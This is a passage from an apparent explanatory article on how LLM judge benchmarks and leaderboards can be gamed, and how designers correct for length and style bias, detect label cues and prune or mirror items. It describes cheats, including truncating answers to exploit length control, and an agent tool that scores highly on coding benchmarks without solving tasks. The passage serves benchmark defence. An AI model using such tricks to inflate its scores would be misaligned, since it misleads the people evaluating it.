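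*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes this attack as largely detectable by perplexity. That may be true of the added string, which looks like gibberish, but it conflicts with the result for the hand-written text.

The GPT-4 Turbo judge dates from November 2023, so we can't tell from these scores how well the same text would work on a judge from late 2026. Even if this text were blocked, a cheater could search for another that works on the new judge.

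### A category-based trick that failed

Feuer and colleagues also tested a trick that depended on the type of prompt. Earlier research had found that judges give higher marks to answers with references, even irrelevant ones. Feuer's team sorted Arena-Hard-Auto's 250 topic labels into 11 broad groups, such as web development and cybersecurity, collected real references for each group, and added them to the end of every answer on a matching prompt.

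The score fell by 49%. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, often gave "unnecessary" citations as a reason for the lower mark. In a second version, the researchers chose five to seven references to fit GPT-4's answer to each question and spread them through the text. The score still fell by 48%, so a poor match between the references and the questions was probably not the main problem.

The submission therefore needs both to recognise the category and to use a cue that the judge rewards. A cue that worked on one judge can lower the score from another. Arena-Hard-Auto's standard judge instructions favour answers that are concise and relevant throughout, which may explain the penalty.

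The experiment is weak evidence against category-based gaming in general. It tested one kind of cue on one judge, and it used that cue in every category instead of, for example, adding references to scientific answers but not casual ones. The losses are also relative to a starting score that was probably low. A similar model scored only 4.3 on Arena-Hard-Auto with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so a loss of half would be about two points.

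Alazraki and colleagues later tested invented book citations on MT-Bench, with a different judge, Command R+. The average marks of three models changed by +0.11, +0.08 and −0.06, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. Padding the answers had little effect on two of the models' marks and lowered the third's by 0.17 points.

Their own method adapted to each question and did better. They trained a small model, with the judge's marks as the reward, to read a question and write extra instructions for the model that answers it. Marks rose by 0.64, 0.35 and 0.16 points for the three models. Perplexity did not reveal the attack, and human evaluators rarely noticed it.

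Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a category rule, because the instructions can change with the kind of question. The largest gains came in reasoning and mathematics. But good instructions can also improve an answer, so we cannot tell from the judge's higher marks how much of the gain came from matching its biases.

### Correcting the score for length

Instead of changing the judge, a benchmark's designers can estimate how much a bias contributed to each score and subtract it. Dubois and colleagues did this for length on AlpacaEval. Their formula predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

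P(submission wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + φ × d + h)))

The term s is the submission's general strength compared with the reference model. The difference in length is d, which is positive for a longer answer, and φ (phi) is the effect of length on the verdict. The last term, h, accounts for the difficulty of the prompt.

To calculate d, the researchers divide the difference in length by its standard deviation and apply the tanh function. This keeps d between −1 and 1, so lengthening an already long answer has little further effect.

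The correction has four steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each prompt from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. For each submission, find the values of s, φ and its sensitivity to difficulty that best fit the judge's verdicts.
3. Set d to zero, as if both answers had the same length.
4. Recalculate the probability of winning on each prompt, and take the average.

Suppose a submission has s = −0.4 and φ = 0.9, and ignore difficulty. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference answers, d is 0.76 and the formula gives a win rate of 57%. With d set to zero, the win rate is 40%, so the submission appeared to beat the reference model only because its answers were longer.

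On the real leaderboard, the correction greatly reduced the reward for verbosity. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions. A GPT-4 model from June 2023, whose answers were short, rose 20 places, and Guanaco 13B, which wrote long, low-quality answers, fell 12.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Voters prefer longer answers too, so agreement with them cannot show that the correction removed all of the bias.

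The correction also created a new way to cheat. A submitter could cut most answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long. Nearly all the losses would then come from very short answers, and the regression would attribute them to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

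A simpler correction was much easier to exploit. It averages the submission's win rate on prompts where its answer was longer and its win rate on prompts where its answer was shorter. The same cheat gained 40.8 points under this method, compared with 8.5 under the regression.

Length control also raised the null model's score. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 76.9%, almost 10 points below its length-controlled win rate, because its text was short.

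### Style control on the Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a similar correction for the Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time. The ordinary Arena rating comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and style control adds terms for differences in style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

The β values are the models' ratings. The z values compare the two answers on length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages, and each γ (gamma) is the effect of one of these features on votes. The regression estimates the β and γ values together from the votes, and the leaderboard ranks models by β alone.

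Each z starts as the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, divided by the sum of those values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal in length (20/1,020, or 0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (20/60, or 0.33). LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale so that their effects could be compared.

| | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
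|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four features in the regression | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length had by far the largest effect. An answer one unit longer on this scale would win about 56% of votes against an equally good opponent. The effect of lists fell by almost three quarters once the regression accounted for length, so lists probably seemed to appeal to voters mostly because answers with lists tended to be longer.

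Style control moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes do not prove that voters were wrong. LMSYS points out that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so style control may remove credit that the answer deserved.

Arena later tested a version of style control that also adjusts for emojis and tone, using another language model to classify the tone of each answer. Grok-3 and the customised Llama 4 model fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The original style control had left these advantages in place because nobody had specified emojis or tone as features to control for.

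### When a bias changes direction

Even when designers correct for a known feature such as length, the correction can miss some of its effect. AlpacaEval's formula has one length effect for each submission and the Arena's has one for all models, but neither has a separate effect for each category of prompt.

Imagine a judge that prefers long answers to open-ended questions and short answers to factual ones, with half the prompts of each kind. A submission is exactly as good as the reference model, but it writes longer answers to the open-ended questions (d = 0.8) and shorter answers to the factual ones (d = −0.8). If the true effect of length is +1 for open-ended questions and −1 for factual ones, length adds 0.8 to the exponent in both cases:

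| Kind of prompt | d | True effect of length | Contribution | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 0.8 | +1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Factual | −0.8 | −1 | 0.8 | 69% |

The submission wins 69% of the time whether its answer is longer or shorter. In AlpacaEval's regression, length would therefore appear to have no effect, and the submission would appear to be stronger. The corrected win rate would still be 69%, when a fair score would be 50%. The Arena's regression would fail in a similar way if the two opposite effects cancelled out across all the votes.

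Fitting a separate length effect for each category would fix this if lengths vary enough within each category to estimate it. A leaderboard fitted only to one category's votes would also have its own length effect.

Reversals of this kind probably occur on the Arena. Arena found that neutral answers usually lost to positive ones, but that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that many of these wins came from prompts such as "Roast me", in which users asked the chatbot to insult them. A model that recognised such requests could be rude when rudeness wins votes and cheerful the rest of the time. A correction that estimates a single effect for each tone would adjust only for that tone's average effect across prompts.

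According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently on the leaderboard for models that search the web than in ordinary chat, so that leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025. The changelog lists no later change to that default through October 2026.

Arena still uses style control elsewhere, according to its *FAQ*, and it has added corrections for other biases. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. When voting in these comparisons, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. In May 2026 Arena added a term to the regression to correct for each bias.

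Outsiders can look for biases that the current terms miss. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says the site releases its ranking code and a fraction of its data. A researcher could use these to estimate the effect of length for each kind of prompt and see whether its direction changes.

Another option is to rely less on votes. Agent Arena, a leaderboard that Arena launched in June 2026 for models that carry out tasks, uses signals such as whether users download the files a model produces. But one signal originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September 2026 Arena changed the signal to give credit for getting things right the first time.

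## Finding exploitable cues before release and removing the items that carry them

Builders can search a benchmark for label cues before they publish it. The oldest method is a partial-input baseline. The builder trains a model on only part of each item, leaving out something a person would need to answer it, and counts how often the model is still right. If the model does much better than guessing, that part of the input contains cues to some of the labels.

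### Classifiers that saw half of each item

Partial-input baselines became well known in 2018 through natural language inference. Each item in this task has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A model must decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true, or definitely false. The hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network. The table gives their results on two large datasets.

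| Dataset | Study | Hypothesis only | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 55.5% | 35.5% |

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label would. On one of the six, their model scored 86.6% without the premise, while the best published result was 80.6%.

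In SNLI and MultiNLI, the cues came from how crowd workers wrote the items. They read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To write a false one, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "never". To write a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Hypotheses that might be true tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or a detail. SNLI's instructions may have made this worse, because their example of a true hypothesis contained "animals" and "outdoors", and both ideas became cues in the data.

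Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three published models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The difference may be partly because items without an obvious cue are also harder to reason about.

Having language models write the items does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in data from three models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did better on the other models' data than on SNLI, so the models may share writing habits. The answer options in multiple-choice tests can also reveal which one is correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a small language model trained only on the answer options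 did well on new items from popular benchmarks without seeing the questions.

### Training on the test set to find its weaknesses

A partial-input baseline usually needs a training set made in the same way as the test, and many new benchmarks have none. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, use the test items themselves. Their Test-set Stress-Test is for benchmarks that ask questions about images or videos, and it hides the image or video from the model:

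1. Split the questions at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Train a language model on the text and correct answers of four folds.
3. Score it on the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the unseen one, and average the scores.
5. Subtract the score of the same language model without this training.

The last step separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the test. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model, with gains calculated from unrounded scores.

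| Benchmark | What it tests | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Spatial reasoning about videos of rooms | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Counting, position and depth in images | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | Mixed questions chosen to require the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | General questions about videos | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | Academic questions with images | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

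Most questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from templates, and their answers follow patterns. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions about whether books or another object is closer, the answer is the books. VSI-Bench also has questions about the size of objects such as dishwashers. Their sizes hardly vary, so a model can learn the usual answer.

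Training on some MMMU questions barely helped a model answer the rest without the image, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly that way. This success probably comes from what a model learned before it saw the benchmark. A benchmark builder could vary the answers in VSI-Bench and replace the MMMU questions that general knowledge can answer.

An ordinary blind test, which only runs an untrained model without the image, would not show this distinction. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

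The test takes little compute. Running it on VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions took about 36 minutes on one processor. But its result is a lower bound on what someone could exploit, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. The result also varies between reruns and with the scoring method. The gain on CV-Bench ranged from about 13 to 18 points across reruns, and the gain on MMMU was 5.4 points when Brown and colleagues counted correct choices instead of averaging the probability of the correct option.

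Random folds can also inflate the trained model's score, since two questions about the same room may end up in different folds. Keeping each room's questions in the same fold lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, to 17.0 points.

### Training data that carries the shortcut

A model can learn a benchmark's shortcuts without training on the benchmark's own questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms, and trained a video model on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The new questions had the same regularities as the test, so the model could get most of the improvement without using the video.

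The same can happen with judges. Preference pairs that match human solutions with a language model's faulty ones will probably reproduce the length bias of RewardBench's mathematics section, even if the problems are new. A search for copied text would find nothing, because the training set shares the benchmark's construction method but not its items. Keeping the test secret would not help either if the method is public.

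### Three classifiers for a judge benchmark

Benchmarks for judges are harder to test by hiding part of the input than visual benchmarks, where the image is the obvious part to hide, because a category rule combines information from the prompt and the answers. If two categories have opposite length biases, a classifier that sees only the lengths can score 50%, and the benchmark looks sound. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed with synthetic and real data that a partial-input baseline can miss a trivial pattern that appears only in the full input.

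Benchmark developers can adapt the Stress-Test by training three classifiers on the same folds and comparing their scores. The right-hand column uses the length biases that Vu and colleagues measured on RewardBench.

| What the classifier sees | What the score measures | RewardBench, length only |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's category | A check for mistakes in the setup | 50.0 |
| Cues in the answers | What one rule for all prompts can earn | 57.1 |
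| Both | What a category rule can earn | 71.6 |

The difference between the last two scores, here 14.5 points, is the gain from recognising the category. The category alone should never beat guessing, because it is the same for both answers in a pair. If it does, there is another problem, such as a file that lists the chosen answer first more often in some categories.

The classifiers can be very simple. Let f(a) be a list of measurements of an answer, such as its length and the number of apologies. The classifier that sees only cues learns one list of weights, w, and picks the first answer if

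w · (f(a₁) − f(a₂)) > 0

The third classifier learns separate weights for each category. Adding a category bonus to each answer's score would not be enough, since both answers would get the same bonus and it would cancel out.

Four precautions matter:

- **Use a short list of cues rather than the full answers.** A program in an answer reveals that the prompt was about coding. A classifier that read the full text could therefore apply a category rule without seeing the prompt, and the comparison would understate the gain.
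- **Keep related items in the same fold.** RewardBench's coding pairs use the same 164 problems in six programming languages.
- **Score only unseen items.** This removes the points that a rule with many small categories would otherwise gain by luck.
- **Weight the categories as the leaderboard does.** A cue in a small section can be worth more than a stronger cue in a large one.

An automated search such as Ravuru and Srivastava's can produce the list of cues. If two cues work only in combination, a linear classifier will miss them, so the measured gain is again a lower bound.

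A language model given the full answers without the prompt might work out what the prompt was and then judge the answers properly. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues for this reason that success from the options alone doesn't prove that a multiple-choice test is flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026) offers a way to check whether models have inferred the question. Three language models choose an answer from the options and guess the original question. The tool flags an item only if they choose correctly but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. A builder could ask the model to guess the prompt in the same way.

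### The style check in Personalized RewardBench

At least one recent benchmark for judges, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026), has reported a partial-input test. The benchmark is meant to measure whether a judge can tell which answer suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each of 2,830 questions. For the chosen answer, it received a list of what the user cared about, and for the rejected answer, it had to avoid those points.

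Ma and colleagues then trained two classifiers on style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measurements, including answer length and average sentence length.

| | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five measurements | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Best judge (Gemini 3 Flash) | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

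Neither style classifier exceeded 65%, so Ma and colleagues concluded that they had ruled out stylistic shortcuts. But guessing scores 50%, and in each of the three domains the better classifier beat guessing by more than half as much as the best judge did. In the arts, the function-word classifier scored higher than 9 of the 17 general-purpose judges they tested. The classifiers had the advantage of training on four fifths of the benchmark, and the remaining fifth is small enough for luck to move their scores by several points.

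The true weakness could be larger, because Ma and colleagues do not say whether the classifiers labelled answers one at a time or compared the two in a pair. If the classifiers labelled single answers, an accuracy of 65% would correspond to about 71% on pairs, assuming their scores follow bell curves of equal width and are independent within a pair.

In a second check, another model paraphrased every answer, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. This suggests that these six do not depend on exact wording. The shortcut may still remain, because a paraphrase can preserve an answer's length and number of sentences. Ma and colleagues did not report the style classifiers' accuracy on the paraphrased answers, which would have tested this directly.

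### When a judge uses the cue

A partial-input baseline measures which cues a model could exploit, but finding out whether an existing model exploits them requires a separate test. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran such a test for natural language inference. They edited the context of items that a simple model could solve from superficial cues, so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert is false if the premise puts her in a green field and true if it puts her in the Sahara.

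A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the edited items their old labels and get them wrong. The tested model had trained on data full of cues, but it labelled 75% to 90% of the items correctly for seven of the eight kinds of edit. For the eighth, which changed a hypothesis from one that might be true to one that must be true, it labelled only 42% correctly.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced one part of each item in ten datasets with the same part of another item, chosen at random, and checked whether the prediction changed. Reliance on cues varied mainly with the dataset. As GPT-3 saw more worked examples, its predictions changed less often after the swap, even though its test accuracy rose.

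Training seems to matter a great deal for judges. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and identifies the step that caused the failure. In one of them, Who&When Pro, the builders created failures by inserting an instruction at one step. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scored each step separately, so it could not check a step against the rest of the log. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read the full logs, found it in 58.8% of the 311 runs.

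Those 311 runs also had a simpler cue. The agent's written reasoning almost always stopped after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained four judges on the benchmark's labels, and all scored at least 99.7%. They then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, which moved the cue but left the error in place.

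| | Original score | Loss after the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| Judges trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | 31–99 points |
| Prompted judges with no such training | 56–59% | At most 9 points |

The cue was equally available to all the judges, but only the trained ones relied heavily on it. A leaderboard would have scored the trained judges about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Builders of judge benchmarks can run the same kind of test by shortening or lengthening answers without changing their quality, then checking which submitted judges' verdicts change.

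A step's position can be a cue even when nobody inserts errors. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), many failed runs contain no single step that made success impossible. In those runs, the labelled step is almost always the one where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is usually right.

### Removing the items that carry a cue

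Once builders know which items a blind model can answer, they can delete them. Brown and colleagues' automated method, Iterative Bias Pruning, scores each question by how well the blind model predicts its answer. It then removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions and rescores the rest, repeating until it reaches a limit on removals or no question scores above a threshold.

The repeated testing is necessary because deleting items can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every false hypothesis that contains "no". The word would then appear mostly in hypotheses with the other two labels, so a classifier could use it to rule out "false".

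Brown and colleagues also released a smaller version of VSI-Bench called VSI-Bench-Debiased. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%), using hand-written filters for each type of question instead of the automated method. The table shows the effect on the video model they had trained on 10,000 similar questions.

| | Without video | With video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 44.7 | 57.1 | 12.4 |
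| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 32.0 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
| Random removal of 54% | – | – | 12.4 |

The blind score had to fall because the filters removed questions that a blind model could answer. The difference between the two scores is more informative because it measures how much the video helps. Random removal left this difference unchanged on average, so the increase came from which questions the filters removed, not from the test being smaller. The automated method also beat random removal when it worked within each question type, with a difference of 14.1 to 14.7 points at the same removal rate.

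On MMMU, where the Stress-Test had found little for a model to learn, removing 100 questions raised another model's difference from 6.7 to 7.5 points. The new figure is well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points that Brown and colleagues got when they removed questions at random 1,000 times.

#### What pruning costs

Pruning changes the mix of items. The filters removed 85.7% of VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the pruned set as a separate test, not a replacement. The pruned set still has shortcuts, since training on similar questions raised the blind score from 20.3 to 32.0. They did not repeat the Stress-Test on it.

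The tool also affects which items are removed. Brown and colleagues ran a second version of their test that used hand-picked features instead of a language model. Of the 1,132 questions that at least one version removed, both removed only 68.

Changing the mix of inserted and natural errors can change which judge ranks first. Xu and Gao found this in AFTraj, another benchmark of failed agent runs, in which 66.3% of the errors are inserted and the rest occurred naturally. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read only one turn at a time each scored 50.3%. The classifier was 17.6 points better on inserted errors and GPT-4.1 was 34.5 points better on natural ones, so removing some errors of either kind would break the tie.

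RewardBench shows how expensive pruning can be when a bias is strong. Suppose its builders deleted pairs until the longer answer was right exactly half the time in every category. Ignoring ties in length, the biases imply these losses:

| Category | Pairs now | Pairs left | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 150 | 58% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 270 | 41% |
| Mathematics | 447 | 58 | 87% |
| Code | 984 | 702 | 29% |
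| Safety | 740 | 620 | 16% |

The benchmark would keep 1,800 of its 2,985 pairs, but only 58 of them would be mathematics pairs. The standard error on mathematics for a judge that is right 90% of the time would rise from 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. Half of those 58 pairs would be the unusual ones in which the reference solution is longer than the wrong answer.

The safety category would lose the fewest pairs and might still be exploitable, because opposite biases for harmful and harmless requests probably offset each other in its total. Benchmark builders would have to balance the two kinds of request separately.

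### Audits for wrong labels and broken scoring

Some items are worth removing because their labels are wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such items in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Here, the test-takers were 114 models. The chance that a model with ability θ agrees with an item's label is

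P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, c is the chance of agreement for very weak models, and d is the chance for very strong ones. If a label is right, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, with d fixed at 1 and at 0, and flagged it if 0 fitted better, which means that stronger models were more likely to reject the label.

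Excluding items with no clear best answer, GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled. It did so after reading several strong models' arguments, so the figure could reflect those models' mistakes. The method flagged 32% of the hardest chat items in RM-Bench, 21% of the Precise IF items in RewardBench 2 and 13% of RewardBench's Chat section. Many of the RM-Bench items pair a very brief "better" answer with a detailed one that contains a small error.

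Wrong labels can also reveal an unusual submission. Land and Bikel found that Skywork's V2 Llama 8B reward model agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for the other reward models. The Skywork model may have trained on related data or learned the benchmark builders' labelling habits. Land and Bikel could not check because Skywork has not released the V2 training data.

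This audit does not replace a search for label cues, because length can predict labels even when they are correct. It flagged fewer than 1% of the items in RewardBench's Reasoning section, where nearly all the labels are correct but the length bias is the strongest in the benchmark.

Benchmarks for AI agents can also have flaws in their scoring software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, a nine-line file was enough to mark every test as passed.

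A second agent then repaired the benchmarks. One round of repairs blocked almost all the original exploits, but a new search found others, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds brought the share below 10%, and on two of them to zero. The benchmarks that were harder to repair had problems that only a redesign could fix, such as running the agent and the scoring program in the same process.

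## Building test items so that surface cues stop paying

Deleting the items that carry a cue would leave only 58 of the 447 mathematics pairs in RewardBench. A builder can instead keep every item and add a matching version in which the cue favours the other answer. RM-Bench, an October 2024 test for reward models, does this for length and formatting.

### RM-Bench's nine pairings

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) starts with one right and one wrong answer to each of 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so knowing which model wrote one rarely reveals whether it is right. The exception is 284 harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics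 and code, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

GPT-4o's answers are usually detailed and formatted in Markdown, with headings, lists and bold type. The researchers had it remove the formatting from each answer and then summarise the plain version, which gave three styles of every answer. They paired each style of the chosen answer with each style of the rejected one and sorted the nine pairings into three splits:

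| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has the richer style in the Easy pairings, and the wrong answer does in the Hard ones. The overall score weights all nine pairings equally.

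### Why a style rule earns 50%

For a given prompt, a rule that uses only the prompt and the styles of the two answers picks style s over style t with some probability q. The rule is right with probability q when the chosen answer has style s and the rejected one has style t, and with probability 1 − q when the styles are swapped. On average, it therefore gets exactly one of the two pairings right, whatever q is.

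The nine pairings contain three such mirrored pairs, worth three wins. In the other three pairings both answers have the same style, so the rule can only guess and wins half of them:

score = (3 + 3 × ½) / 9 = 50%

The result is the same even if q differs from prompt to prompt. Recognising the category, or even using a separate rule for every prompt, therefore still gives 50%. On RewardBench, by contrast, using ever finer categories eventually produces an answer key.

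The proof covers the three style labels but not exact answer length, and the length differences are not perfectly symmetric. In chat, a rejected answer with Markdown is on average 138 tokens longer than a detailed chosen answer without it. When the chosen answer has the Markdown, the difference is only 17 tokens. A rule that picks the shorter answer could therefore choose correctly in most pairings of the first kind and a fair share of the second, so it might score above 50% in chat. In mathematics, the same two differences are 220 and 216 tokens, which leaves almost nothing to exploit.

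The proof also doesn't cover refusals. A refusal is the right answer for 284 of the 441 safety prompts, so always choosing the refusal would score 64.4% in that domain.

### What happens when only the Hard split counts

Mirrored pairs protect against surface cues only if a paper reports results for both halves of each pair. A rule that always picks the plainer answer scores 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy, so it would look perfect if the paper reported only Hard.

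| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the plainer answer | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2023) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork V2 flagship (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

Skywork's 2024 model had the best average of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than guessing on Hard. It scored 28.4% on Hard mathematics and 30.7% on Hard code. SOLAR ranked 14th overall but had the highest Hard score among the top 20. It did better on Hard than on Easy, which suggests a mild preference for plain answers.

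The V2 flagship's scores on Easy and Hard differ by only 4.1 points, so a preference for one style explains little of its result. Balancing the styles does not rule out contamination, however, and the five-letter test on JudgeBench gave some reason to suspect that this model was overfitted. Skywork's V2 model with the same base but less training data averaged 92.8% on RM-Bench, the best result in Chen and colleagues' June 2026 comparison.

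Some researchers still report Hard by itself. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edited five reward models to rely less on features such as length and confidence. Their main results show an average rise on Hard from 52.5% to 60.8% but include no Easy scores, so the rise alone could reflect either better judgment or a new preference for plain answers. They provide more helpful evidence from training a small language model with one of the reward models, with and without the edit. Training with the edited version led to shorter answers (285 words on average instead of 331), and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality slightly higher.

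The missing Easy scores matter because scores on the two splits often move in opposite directions. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing debiasing methods consistently raised Hard scores and lowered Easy scores.

### Training against the benchmark's own splits

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used RM-Bench to decide how much weight each training example should get. Their method has four steps:

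1. Train an ordinary reward model. They used Google's Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 of Skywork's older preference pairs.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of the model. For each training pair, measure how the loss on that pair (the error that training tries to reduce) varies with the loss on each RM-Bench split.
3. Use these links to calculate a weight for every pair, so that training should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard.
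4. Train a new model with the weights. About 5% of them came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels.

They also tried a finer target with 15 parts, one for each of the three splits in each of five categories. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
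| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-part target, the RM-Bench Hard score rose by 14.2 points, the Easy score fell by 14.0, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 1.4. The RM-Bench average hardly changed, so the new model was not a better judge overall by that measure.

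The results differed by category. In chat, the model seems to have lost its style bias. Its Easy score fell from 90.5 to 65.5 and its Hard score rose from 29.9 to 65.9, while its average over the three splits rose by 4.0 points. In code, Hard stayed at about 29% and Easy at about 73%, so the bias was as strong as before.

On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a short refusal, the Easy score fell from 96.3 to 52.2. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs of the same kind. The method had treated these pairs as examples of length bias, cut their average weight to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. When the researchers reset the weights to 1, the Easy score fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the overall gain on Hard remained.

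#### The length-only comparison

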